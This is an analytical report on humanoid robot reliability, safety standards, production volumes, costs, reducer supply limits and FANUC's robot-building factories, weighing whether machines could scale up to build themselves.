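A shop is a less predictable place to work than a production line. In November 2026, AgiBot put six humanoids to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store, according to a robotics newsletter cited in *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026). Four finished, one couldn't get past a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock shelves. Together they completed 1,730 tasks, or about 12 per robot per hour if all six are counted for the full day. That same week, Xiaomi reported that two of its humanoids had sorted parts for eight hours without a malfunction. That result looks better than AgiBot's but is less informative, because Xiaomi wouldn't say how many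 parts they sorted.

AgiBot has also proposed a measure of robots' work, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. A robot that stays upright all day but sorts almost nothing would score low. The measure would not show how often robots fail, because one long stoppage and fifty short ones can produce the same score.

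### Heat, batteries and a loose cable

An electric motor that has to push twice as hard produces about four times as much heat in its windings, because its turning force is roughly proportional to the current, while the heat grows with the square of the current. Holding a crouch is especially hard on a robot's knee motors, because they push hard without moving and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat.

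Unitree's G1 is the best-known example. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a year or two ago it could carry a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most before it had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. Unitree has since improved the design, and the G1 now works for 5 to 15 minutes and rests for 10, according to Understanding AI. It can work between a third and three-fifths of the time, up from a seventh at best.

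The humanoid in the TWIST teleoperation experiments also overheated, especially when it crouched. The researchers had to let its motors cool between tests, and it shut down and collapsed if it ran for too long. The problem may be less severe in robots more expensive than Unitree's, which use cheaper parts to keep prices low. Researchers also buy so many Unitree robots that outsiders know more about their faults than about those of other brands. Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW, which suggests that overheating doesn't limit every humanoid to a few minutes of work, although they were carrying sheet metal rather than crouching.

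Batteries also interrupt the work, but more predictably. Digit runs for about four hours on a charge, according to Tech Briefs, and works up to 20 hours a day, according to GeekWire. A 20-hour day would take five charges and leave four hours for charging, or 48 minutes per charge. The owner would need six robots to keep five workstations running around the clock. Agility hopes faster charging will let its next version work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*).

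Owners can't plan for a fault they don't know about. Velagapudi told Understanding AI about a few Digits that had been working for some time when they began to fall over. One leg failed whenever the robot crouched but worked perfectly once the robot stood up again. Agility's engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, until crouching pulled one of its cables loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, so an inspection of a faulty robot that was standing up would have missed the problem. A short test of a new robot would have missed it too, because the fault appeared only after thousands of steps.

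### Why a legged robot can't simply be switched off

Most industrial machines become safer when their power is cut, but a legged humanoid needs its motors to balance and falls over without them. A flat battery, an overheated motor or a loose cable can therefore make it fall and injure anyone close by.

This also complicates the emergency stop. Digit has a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, according to Automation World. That helps when a person presses the button on a working robot, but it can't prevent a fall if a fault has already disabled a leg.

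Wheeled warehouse robots keep people safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when somebody comes too close. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Wise points out that this principle doesn't suit a humanoid, whose purpose is to touch things. She distinguishes robots that can share a space with people from those that can also handle the same object as a person at the same time. In 2025, she said no humanoid met even the first standard.

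Agility's Digit still works in a guarded cell, separated from people. The company plans to let it out soon and have it slow down or stop when a person approaches. Velagapudi said in July 2026 that all humanoids still worked in such cells, but that is too broad, because AgiBot says its robots already work in shops and hospitality. Even 1X, whose home robot is light and yielding, won't let families with young children join its trial.

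No published international standard covers legged robots in factories. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed one, it explained that its rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, its rules for driverless trucks exclude machines that have to balance, and another standard that covers mobile robots doesn't apply to industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO. It has since become a committee draft, an early version that the committee is still reviewing. Automation World wrote in July 2025 that the standard could take up to four years to complete. It will apply only to industrial workplaces closed to the public, and ISO excludes robots that handle dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover how to install the robots for particular jobs.

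### What would change in a factory without people

Velagapudi expects safety to matter more than batteries or better hardware over the next five years. In a factory without people, batteries and hardware would matter more. The robots would need no fences or sensors to detect workers, and a standard written to protect people would hardly matter. A falling robot could still break itself or its load and block the aisle until another machine cleared it away, but a wheeled base would prevent most falls.

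Overheating, flat batteries and worn cables would remain. The owner could get around some of these by plugging robots into the wall, fitting larger motors or buying spares. If each robot worked 15 minutes out of every 25, five robots could cover three workstations. Spares help less when every robot has the same hidden fault. A factory that had built thousands of Digits before the first circuit board failed would have had to repair all of the robots.

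Advocates of fast growth have a good answer to the objection that a 99 per cent success rate is too low. Frequent errors are a problem for a company largely because it has to pay a person to deal with them, but in an automated factory another robot could do it. If each robot needed five minutes of help every hour and a half, one helper could look after 18 robots. About 5 per cent of the factory's workforce would be helpers, which would hardly slow its growth.

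But the helper would have to succeed where the other robot had failed. Picking up a dropped part may be easy, but an identical robot would probably fail to deal with the same rubbish bin. Repairs are even harder. An advanced AI might have traced Digit's fault faster than Agility's engineers did, but a machine would still have had to open the leg, replace the board and reconnect the cable. None of the work records includes a robot repairing another robot. Until robots can do that, a factory without people would permanently lose every robot that broke down.

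## What production volumes and prices show

Factories have begun to build humanoids by the thousand, which is evidence that some makers can produce the same design repeatedly. But most buyers want the robots for shows, research, training data or reception work, and the cheapest models aren't meant for factory jobs. Production volumes and prices are therefore less informative than they seem about robots that could build other robots.

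### Which robots count

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, gives the lowest count for 2025, at about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold. The figure covers only robots over 140 cm tall for commercial and professional use, according to the IFR press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The robots must look human and work autonomously in places designed for people, but they don't need legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The IFR leaves out consumer and military models. It also counts only a sample of suppliers and doesn't scale the result up to the whole industry, so its figure is probably too low even by its own definition.

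Market researchers give higher totals. Omdia's is about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Particle.news' *Omdia Names Agibot No. 1 in 2025 Humanoid Robot Shipments* gives a more exact figure of 13,317, which it attributes to a Forbes article citing Omdia's data. Counterpoint Research estimates 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Denain and Rivière also estimate 16,000 for Epoch AI, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000.

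Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary just as widely. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000, as does Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES. A Chinese industry body claims over 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The latest count, also from Counterpoint, is more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

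| Period | Who counted | Humanoids | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | About 7,000 | Sales of robots over 140 cm for professional use, from a sample of suppliers |
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 | Shipments, possibly including demonstration units |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | About 16,000 | Installations |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | About 16,000 | Production |
| 2025 | IDC | Over 18,000 | Shipments |
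| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Shipments |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Shipments |
| January to June 2026 | DIGITIMES | Over 22,000 | Shipments; possibly the same count as Counterpoint's |
| January to June 2026 | Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China; method undisclosed |
| January to September 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 38,000 | Shipments |

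The height limit probably explains much of the gap between the IFR and the others. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, and its best-seller, the child-sized G1, is too short for the IFR to include. Whether a source counts production, shipments or sales matters less. 廖 reports from Unitree's listing prospectus that the company built 5,716 humanoids that year and booked sales of 5,215, a difference of about 10 per cent.

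Some of the disagreement comes from error. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 shipments, about a quarter fewer than the prospectus reported. It estimated that Tesla shipped 150 to 500 robots (China Daily, 2026), whereas Counterpoint put Tesla at roughly 800, or around 5 per cent of all the shipments it counted (Gizmochina, 2026).

The Chinese industry body didn't disclose its method, so its figure can't be reconciled with the others. It counted more robots in six months than Counterpoint did in nine. A separate Chinese report gave 14,400 for all of 2025, but comparing that with the 40,000 would be a mistake because the two may have counted different things. Growth rates are more trustworthy when they compare figures from the same firm. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint both found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which means they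 doubled about every six months.

### AgiBot and the consumer robots

AgiBot, the largest maker, shows how fast a company can learn to repeat a build. It took nearly two years to make its first 1,000 robots and about another year to reach 5,000, a rate of roughly 330 a month. It then took only three months to reach 10,000, in March 2026, a rate of roughly 1,670 a month.

AgiBot had produced a total of 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The second 10,000 therefore took five or six months, at 1,700 to 2,000 a month, so production had almost stopped accelerating. Counterpoint's figures are consistent with this, since AgiBot's 28.8 per cent share of the third quarter is about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half of the year. The totals don't show whether demand or factory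 capacity limited production.

Those 20,000 robots include more than one design, since AgiBot has three product lines. According to Counterpoint Research, AgiBot's small X series is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for entertainment, while its G series works on production lines. Unitree is a better example of a company building the same design many times. Its founder says it has made 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024, according to Global Times.

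Small consumer robots could soon far exceed all these figures. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, announced its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later. That is about 360 a day. At that pace it would make 130,000 a year, far more than Counterpoint expects the whole humanoid industry to ship in 2026. Prices start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000. If market researchers count these robots as humanoids, they will report very fast growth for the industry even if the number of robots able to do factory work hasn't changed.

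### Tesla's production line

Tesla hasn't published how many Optimus robots it has made on its new line in Fremont, California. As of early November, Tesla Mag had found no unit count or price in the company's official documents. Tesla labels the operation an "Early Ramp" and gives no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

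According to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had installed most of the equipment for making a million robots a year, but that reaching this rate would probably take a year or longer. Tesla cleared out two electric-car lines in 46 days to make room for the robot line, according to a Russian technology site's article, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). The company still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts, and limits on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets are holding it back. Musk hopes to solve the remaining problems with the robot's design, reliability and working life by the end of 2027, then start delivering to outside customers.

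Optimus therefore lacks the stable, tested design that level 9 of the Defense Department's manufacturing scale requires, regardless of how many robots the line could make. Tesla may still be right to build the line early. It will have saved a year or more if the hand is ready in late 2027, but it will have to replace some of the tooling if the design changes a lot.

### What the buyers want

Most humanoids don't do the kind of work that an industrial explosion would need. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 per cent of deployments in 2025. According to Counterpoint, the uses in the first half of 2026 were:

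- entertainment, performance, data production and research: over 60 per cent
- service and guidance, such as reception work: about 19 per cent
- manufacturing: 13 per cent
- warehousing and logistics: 5 per cent

Factories and warehouses together therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, with about 542,000 installed in 2024. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

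Growth since then has come mostly from parks, shops and other public places. One Chinese theme-park operator, Chimelong, expects to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage and should grow faster in the first half of 2027, according to IT之家.

Smart Analytics Global seems to disagree, since it classes more than 70 per cent of shipments as "industrial and commercial". But Counterpoint's shares for factories, warehouses and service work add up to only about 37 per cent. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" also includes robots that companies hire out for shows, so much of the reported industrial and commercial demand could be for entertainment.

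Some demand also comes from the robot industry itself. Developers buy humanoids to record data for training better ones, and Leju has supplied its Kuavo robots to several training centres. These purchases are sensible investments if the training works, but they could stop if it doesn't. They also don't yet show that anyone can make money from the robots' work.

AgiBot's shipments of thousands of robots show that its suppliers can deliver usable parts, its workers can follow the instructions, and its tests catch enough faults for customers to accept the robots. The forecasts depend on this ability to manufacture at scale, which Packard took well over a year to achieve with the Merlin engine. If somebody finishes a capable robot that uses similar motors, gears and batteries, an experienced workforce will be ready to build it.

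But a manufacturer can learn all of this by building robots that only greet visitors, and robots still have a short record of paid work. Repeat orders from factories would be good evidence that the robots are useful, especially if the factories paid full price after trying them for a year.

### How many factories could make

Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how quickly manufacturers could increase production if a capable humanoid existed. Their estimate for 2030 is in the millions, but they assume the leap in ability and don't predict when it will happen.

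Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. If that continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They call the trend "anomalous" because it began with very few robots and because most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, whose output doubles every ten months. Companies made about 81,000 of those in 2025, mainly for inspection, security and surveillance.

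In China, a manufacturer in a hurry could open a new factory in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant could cut that to 6 to 10 months.

Denain and Rivière used Agility's RoboFab plant to estimate how much space the industry would need. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a planned output of 10,000 humanoids a year, which they reduced to 6,000 to be cautious. At that output per square foot, ten million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the reduced figure is at least twelve times its current output.

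The scarcest parts are the reducers in the joints. Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each type by the number in a typical humanoid:

| Reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | About 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of reducers therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. The limit would be lower in practice, because the calculation leaves no reducers for industrial arms and other machines. Torque sensors and precise encoders would be the next parts to run short, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. If Optimus needs as many reducers as this typical humanoid, Tesla's Fremont line at full speed would use twice the world's current supply of two of the three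 types of reducer.

Suppliers can increase the limit on production. Reducers must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but unlike computer chips, they can be made without clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

They imagine this happening at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably simple hands. They also checked these figures against earlier production surges. American fighter plane output, for example, had been growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Similar accelerations would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by 2030, so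 their more detailed estimate is the more cautious one.

The projection could be too low because it assumes that people run the factories and leaves out robots building robots. It could also be far too high if no capable robot arrives by 2027. Forecasts that don't assume that advance are much lower. IDC expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000.

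### Price, production cost and the cost of an hour's work

A robot's sticker price can differ from its production cost, which is what the maker spends on parts, labour and its factory. A company can charge less than that cost for a while to win customers, or more if customers will pay. Unitree makes an underlying profit, although *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that it fell by 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 as the company spent more on research and sales. Its prices evidently cover its costs overall, but it also sells four-legged robots, so the profit doesn't show whether each type of robot covers its own costs.

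UBTECH's accounts show that it sold 1,079 full-size robots in 2025 and earned about 820 million yuan from them and related services, 廖 reports. That averages roughly 760,000 yuan per robot, or somewhat over $100,000. The robot alone would cost less, since the average includes services.

A factory owner also has to pay for installation, training, repairs, electricity, computing and the people who step in when the robot gets stuck. The IFR lists high training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case, among the main obstacles to wider use. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a simple estimate of some of these costs in his essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* He assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, that yearly maintenance costs a third of its price, and that it draws 300 watts. The table applies these assumptions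 to a robot at today's price and to one at the price he hopes for.

| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $11,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.81 | $0.42 |
| Maintenance | $3.77 | $0.41 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Total | $7.61 | $0.86 |

Todd adds that computing might cost up to $10 an hour at first, but expects it to become negligible within six years.

Per hour of operation, these totals are very low compared with a human wage, but robots have typically taken three to ten times as long as people to handle objects. If the more expensive robot took three times as long, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $23, excluding computing. If the robot also wore out in one year instead of three, that work would cost about $46.

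Human help would cost more than the cheaper robot. If a technician costs $40 an hour and looks after ten robots, that adds $4 an hour to the cost of running each one, nearly five times all the other costs in the second column combined. Below a certain robot price, owners would save far more from more reliable robots than from cheaper ones.

### Ten doublings

Todd expects the price to fall because of the learning curve, the tendency of a product's unit cost to drop by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar panels got about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling. If robots do the same, their cost after *n* doublings is:

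cost = $100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $11,000. Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what it costs to manufacture a car. Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024, so if the first 10,000 robots cost $100,000 each, the price would reach $11,000 after about ten million robots had been made. That would take about 20 years at 500,000 robots a year, the limit set by today's reducer supply, or a year or two at the rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030.

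The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $60,000 at 5 per cent and $600 at 40 per cent. Nobody has yet made enough capable humanoids to know where their rate falls in that range.

AgiBot's customers weren't yet paying less on average in the first half of 2026. The company's revenue per robot shipped was almost the same as in 2025, when it was about 200,000 yuan using Omdia's count. Meanwhile, its cumulative production had roughly tripled, which would cut costs by about 30 per cent on Todd's curve. This is weak early evidence and doesn't refute the curve, because AgiBot may have kept the savings as profit, sold more services or shifted towards expensive models.

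Customers would also have to buy many expensive robots along the way. On Todd's assumptions, making the ten million would cost $145 billion to $180 billion in total. Investors and factory owners could raise that much for profitable robots, but theme parks and university laboratories could not.

Todd goes further, suggesting that robots might eventually cost $2,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so he divides the car's cost by ten, then doubles the result in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. Weight is a poor guide because much of a humanoid's cost is in small, precise parts. His estimate that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years, has the same problem, because he compares the total weight of the cars made each year with the weight of a robot. A billion robots with 22 reducers each would need 22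 billion reducers, about 1,300 times what the world now makes. Todd acknowledges that a particular part might become the bottleneck, and asks readers who know manufacturing for advice.

### When the design changes

Learning curves work best when a company keeps making nearly the same product. Workers get faster at each step, engineers remove waste, and suppliers invest in machines that make one part cheaply. When the company changes the part, it loses some of those savings.

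If a robot initially costs $100,000, including $20,000 for its hands, it costs about $32,800 after five doublings, including $6,600 for the hands. If the maker then switches to a new type of hand that again costs $20,000 a pair, the robot's cost rises to $46,200. If the new hands follow the same curve from the same starting point, the factory has to build about 310,000 more robots before the new hands are as cheap as the old ones.

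A manufacturer could absorb one such interruption. It would keep its savings on the body, and a factory that already makes hundreds of thousands of robots a year would get through the early doublings quickly. But a company that redesigned the hand every year would keep paying early prices for the part that matters most for difficult work.

### Why a small robot is cheap

Noetix, a Chinese company, sells a humanoid called Bumi for less than $1,600. Counterpoint, quoted in Daily Maverick, says such products are designed for interaction and mobility rather than for industrial or service tasks. Most of the price difference between Bumi and more expensive humanoids probably comes from the tasks Bumi doesn't have to do, so its price doesn't prove that manufacturers have already achieved most of the cost reductions that come with production experience.

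Small size alone makes a robot much cheaper to build. A robot with every dimension halved and the same materials weighs an eighth as much. Its arms are also half as long, so the shoulder motor needs only a sixteenth of the turning force to hold an arm out straight. The robot can therefore use much weaker motors, gears and batteries, and a fall causes less damage. A robot that doesn't lift anything is cheaper still, because its shoulder doesn't have to hold a load as well as the arm, as a factory robot's does.

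Small robots show that companies can make cameras, circuit boards and balancing software cheaply enough for a consumer product, and a larger robot could use much of this technology. They provide little evidence about the price of strong joints that last for years, or of a hand that can feel a connector click into place.

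## Whether industrial arms and other specialised machines can be copied instead

An industrial explosion might not need humanoids, because a varied set of machines could together build copies of themselves even if none of them were versatile. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the first autonomous robots may specialise in making more robots, since that work would be so valuable. Factories already own huge numbers of specialised machines with long working records, which makes this argument the best reply to doubts about humanoids. If it is right, the important question is which jobs people still do in a factory full of simpler machines.

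### The industrial arm

The industrial arm is the obvious machine to copy. The first one, the hydraulic Unimate, began unloading hot castings at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots, machine tools and their controllers, developed its first robot in 1974, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION. It had shipped a million by 2023, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). The whole industry made about 570,000 arms in 2025, Denain and Rivière estimate, or roughly 35 for every humanoid.

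Industrial arms do well on all five checks for a mature design. Makers long ago converged on similar designs, and a typical arm is a chain of about six joints, each with an electric motor and a reducer. FANUC sells more than 200 variants, but much of the variation is in size, reach and intended job. Arms also work ordinary shifts in car and electronics plants, not just in demonstrations. Makers' data sheets typically list a repeatability of a few hundredths of a millimetre, which means the arm can return to within that distance of a previous position.

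Endurance is harder to quantify. FANUC's company profile (2026) gives no service life in hours, but it describes how the company tests for endurance. Engineers run many samples at once, under harsher conditions than in a factory, so that wear shows up early. FANUC also promises to maintain a product for as long as the customer uses it. It stocks more than 17,000 types of repair part, including some for discontinued models, and has repaired over 2.1 million items of all kinds. A maker that has done that many repairs knows how its machines fail, and that knowledge is part of what makes a design mature.

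Production is just as well understood. IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, from a few years ago, put FANUC's output at about 8,000 robots a month, with capacity for 11,000. FANUC assembles robots at two sites in Japan, so it has already reproduced the design at a second factory, though under the same management. Plans by Yaskawa, a rival, show that building another factory is now predictable. According to Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production*, Yaskawa expected to spend about 20 billion yen on a two-storey plant that would handle production from motor parts to finished arms. Construction would start in the 2024 fiscal year and production in 2025, raising the group's capacity by half from 5,400 robots a month. If the new plant accounts for the whole increase, it could make about 32,000 arms a year, which works out to roughly 600,000 yen of investment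 per arm of annual capacity. No humanoid maker could yet give such figures as confidently.

### What an arm needs before it can work

A new arm can't do a job until somebody has set it up with a gripper or tool, a fixture that holds each part in exactly the same place, equipment to feed parts in and carry them away, and a program. Binder acknowledges that engineers had to program every motion in advance "at massive cost", because the arms couldn't see or think. Rivière and Denain give the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

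The arm is therefore mature, but each new installation is partly a new design. FANUC's chief executive says the shortage of engineers who can automate a factory is a serious issue. Makers have tried to simplify the work with collaborative robots, which can operate near people and which a worker can teach by moving the arm by hand. But IFR (2025) says even these need trained workers for the investment to pay off.

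Advanced AI would help a great deal with writing programs and designing fixtures, because both are mostly computer work. Copying a whole production line would also help, because the second line could use the same programs and fixture drawings as the first, and engineers would only have to build and adjust it. Copying entire lines, including the equipment around the arms, is therefore a better way to multiply today's machines than copying the arms alone. However, existing lines still rely on people to do the tasks that the machines don't.

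### Closure

A manufacturing system's closure is the share of its own parts and production steps that it can supply itself. The theory behind it comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes his simplest model.

The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. When the machine finds the right part, it attaches that part to the copy and looks for the next. Once the copy's body is complete, the machine copies its own tape into the body and switches the new machine on.

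Sceptics had objected that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by following the instructions on its tape to build the body, then copying the tape without interpreting it. He later gave a formal proof for a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

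The weakness of the simple model is that it assumes a supply of finished parts. Von Neumann pointed out that choosing sufficiently complicated parts makes the whole problem disappear. The NASA team considered a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It "reproduces", but hardly anyone would be impressed. When a company announces that its robots build robots, it is likewise worth asking how finished the parts were when they arrived.

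The NASA team took on a much harder problem when it imagined a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would use local soil to grow and eventually copy itself. The team wrote eleven questions to find gaps in the design, including whether the factory could assemble all its machines, make all the parts, extract all the materials, repair everything and supply enough power. The designers would then ask whether it could do each of these things in sufficient quantity and fast enough. If the answer was no, they could add another machine, but then the factory had to be able to make that machine as well. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, makes the same point about tools. With full closure, a factory makes all its components and every tool used to make them.

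The team quantified closure only for raw materials. It compared three mixtures of chemical elements and calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of useful output.

| Mixture | Elements | Soil per kg of output for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| What US industry consumed in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials, from 1968 US data | 28 | 1,631 kg |
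| The team's own lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three mixtures passed 90 per cent closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil, but obtaining the remaining rare elements took ten to a thousand times as much soil. Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team concluded it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

The team based these figures on the mass of elements, so they don't show that a factory could make 90 to 95 per cent of its own parts, though people sometimes read them that way. To calculate closure for parts, the team would have needed a list of every screw, spring and circuit in the factory, with a way to make each one. Mass is also a poor guide to importance, because a robot that lacks only its computer chips is almost complete by weight but doesn't work.

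The team considered self-replication credible but expected the final design to need significant further research. A separate NASA memorandum, Vontiesenhausen's *Self-replicating systems*, outlined a 20-year development and demonstration programme.

Conditions on Earth are far easier. An automated factory can use ordinary ores and buy the parts it can't make (its "vitamins") from other companies, at least until its demand exceeds their supply. For Freitas and Gilbreath, an industrialised nation is already a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. With trade, the world's industry can supply all its own materials and parts, but it still depends on human labour.

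### How robots make robots today

FANUC has spent more than forty years closing that gap in its own plants. It introduced unmanned machining at night in 1980. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) describes a new factory where many robots assembled motors. By 2014, more than 2,700 robots were at work across FANUC's 20 factories near Mount Fuji, according to *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014).

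The table lists the stages of a robot's production in order. Most of the evidence comes from the company profile and FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, but the entries on wiring and construction come from Rivière and Denain.

| Step | State today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Casting and pressing | Highly automated | Robots cast motor parts, unload them and remove rough edges; they also take out and measure pressed parts |
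| Machining | Largely unattended | Robot cells run through nights and weekends |
| Gear grinding | Unclear | FANUC lists no factory for reducers, so it probably buys them |
| Motors | Highly automated | Machines fetch parts, then assemble, test and pack the motors; FANUC doesn't mention coil winding separately |
| Electronics | Assembly largely unattended | Robots fit circuit boards and fans into amplifier housings; FANUC lists no chip factory |
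| Wiring | Hard to automate | Flexible cables remain difficult, despite CATL's claims for its battery connectors |
| Final assembly | Highly automated | Many robots assemble robots, but FANUC doesn't say that people are absent |
| Testing | Largely unattended | Finished robots travel to a test area and run continuously before inspection |
| Repair | Mostly people | FANUC has over 2,300 service and support staff; software predicts some failures |
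| Building the factory | Mostly people | Specialised machines do single steps such as bricklaying and surveying |

Machining is the most impressive step. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant of about 40,000 square metres that opened in 2018 to make robot parts. Robots with cameras pick raw castings out of a jumbled bin, using a magnet or a suction cup depending on the material. Driverless carts carry the parts between stages, and a conveyor takes them to the robot factory next door. The plant has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and an equal number of robots. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. FANUC considers preventing these minor stoppages the key to running the plant.

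Simple machines such as industrial arms achieve the endurance that humanoids lack by repeating a narrow job in a workspace that engineers have arranged for them. By 2002, FANUC's robot cells could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without people. That is about five times the 140-hour run that AgiBot reported for its G2 humanoid, and FANUC's cells used far older technology.

People still work on the jobs that are hard to arrange in this way. FANUC describes visual inspection and screw inspection as difficult to automate and still unsolved at Tsukuba. At the plant that makes its small machining centres, robots assemble the tool changers by themselves, but people work alongside robots on the spindles, which turn the cutting tools. Workers also help assemble heavy units for its moulding and wire-cutting machines. These gaps matter for closure because FANUC uses its own machining centres to make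 motor parts, so even an arm with no hand-assembled parts may depend on a machine tool that has them.

FANUC's workforce has also grown, from 6,327 employees in the year to March 2016 to 10,113 in the year to March 2025. That is an increase of 60 per cent, while its sales in yen grew by only 28 per cent. Many of the new employees may sell, design or service machines rather than build them, so the increase doesn't prove that automation stalled. It does suggest that a company can automate most of its production and still have plenty of work for people.

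All these accounts come from FANUC, which sells automation and shows its factories to customers. Anderson visited during an open house that drew more than 4,000 customers in five days. The accounts are detailed enough to be credible, particularly since FANUC admits where it still uses people, but none includes the number of hours of human work that go into one robot.

Agility's humanoid plant, RoboFab, provides a rough comparison. Denain and Rivière report plans for 500 staff, or 20 humanoids per employee each year if the plant reaches its target of 10,000 a year. FANUC's parent company has 4,793 employees. At 8,000 robots a month, that is also about 20 robots per employee each year, but its workforce includes researchers and salespeople and also makes motors, controllers and machine tools. RoboFab is still far below its target, but its planned workforce is evidence that even an optimistic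 humanoid maker expects to need people on the production line.

### If one task in twenty stays human

Factory output can grow enormously even if some tasks still need people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose other tasks were automated could move to the remaining one. He adds that by then, somebody will probably have found a way to automate that task too.

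Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and machines take over 95 per cent of their working hours. Five workers can now do the human part of 100 units, so all 100 can do the human part of 2,000. If people keep a share *h* of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*h* before labour runs short. The table also shows how long that growth would take if output doubled every year.

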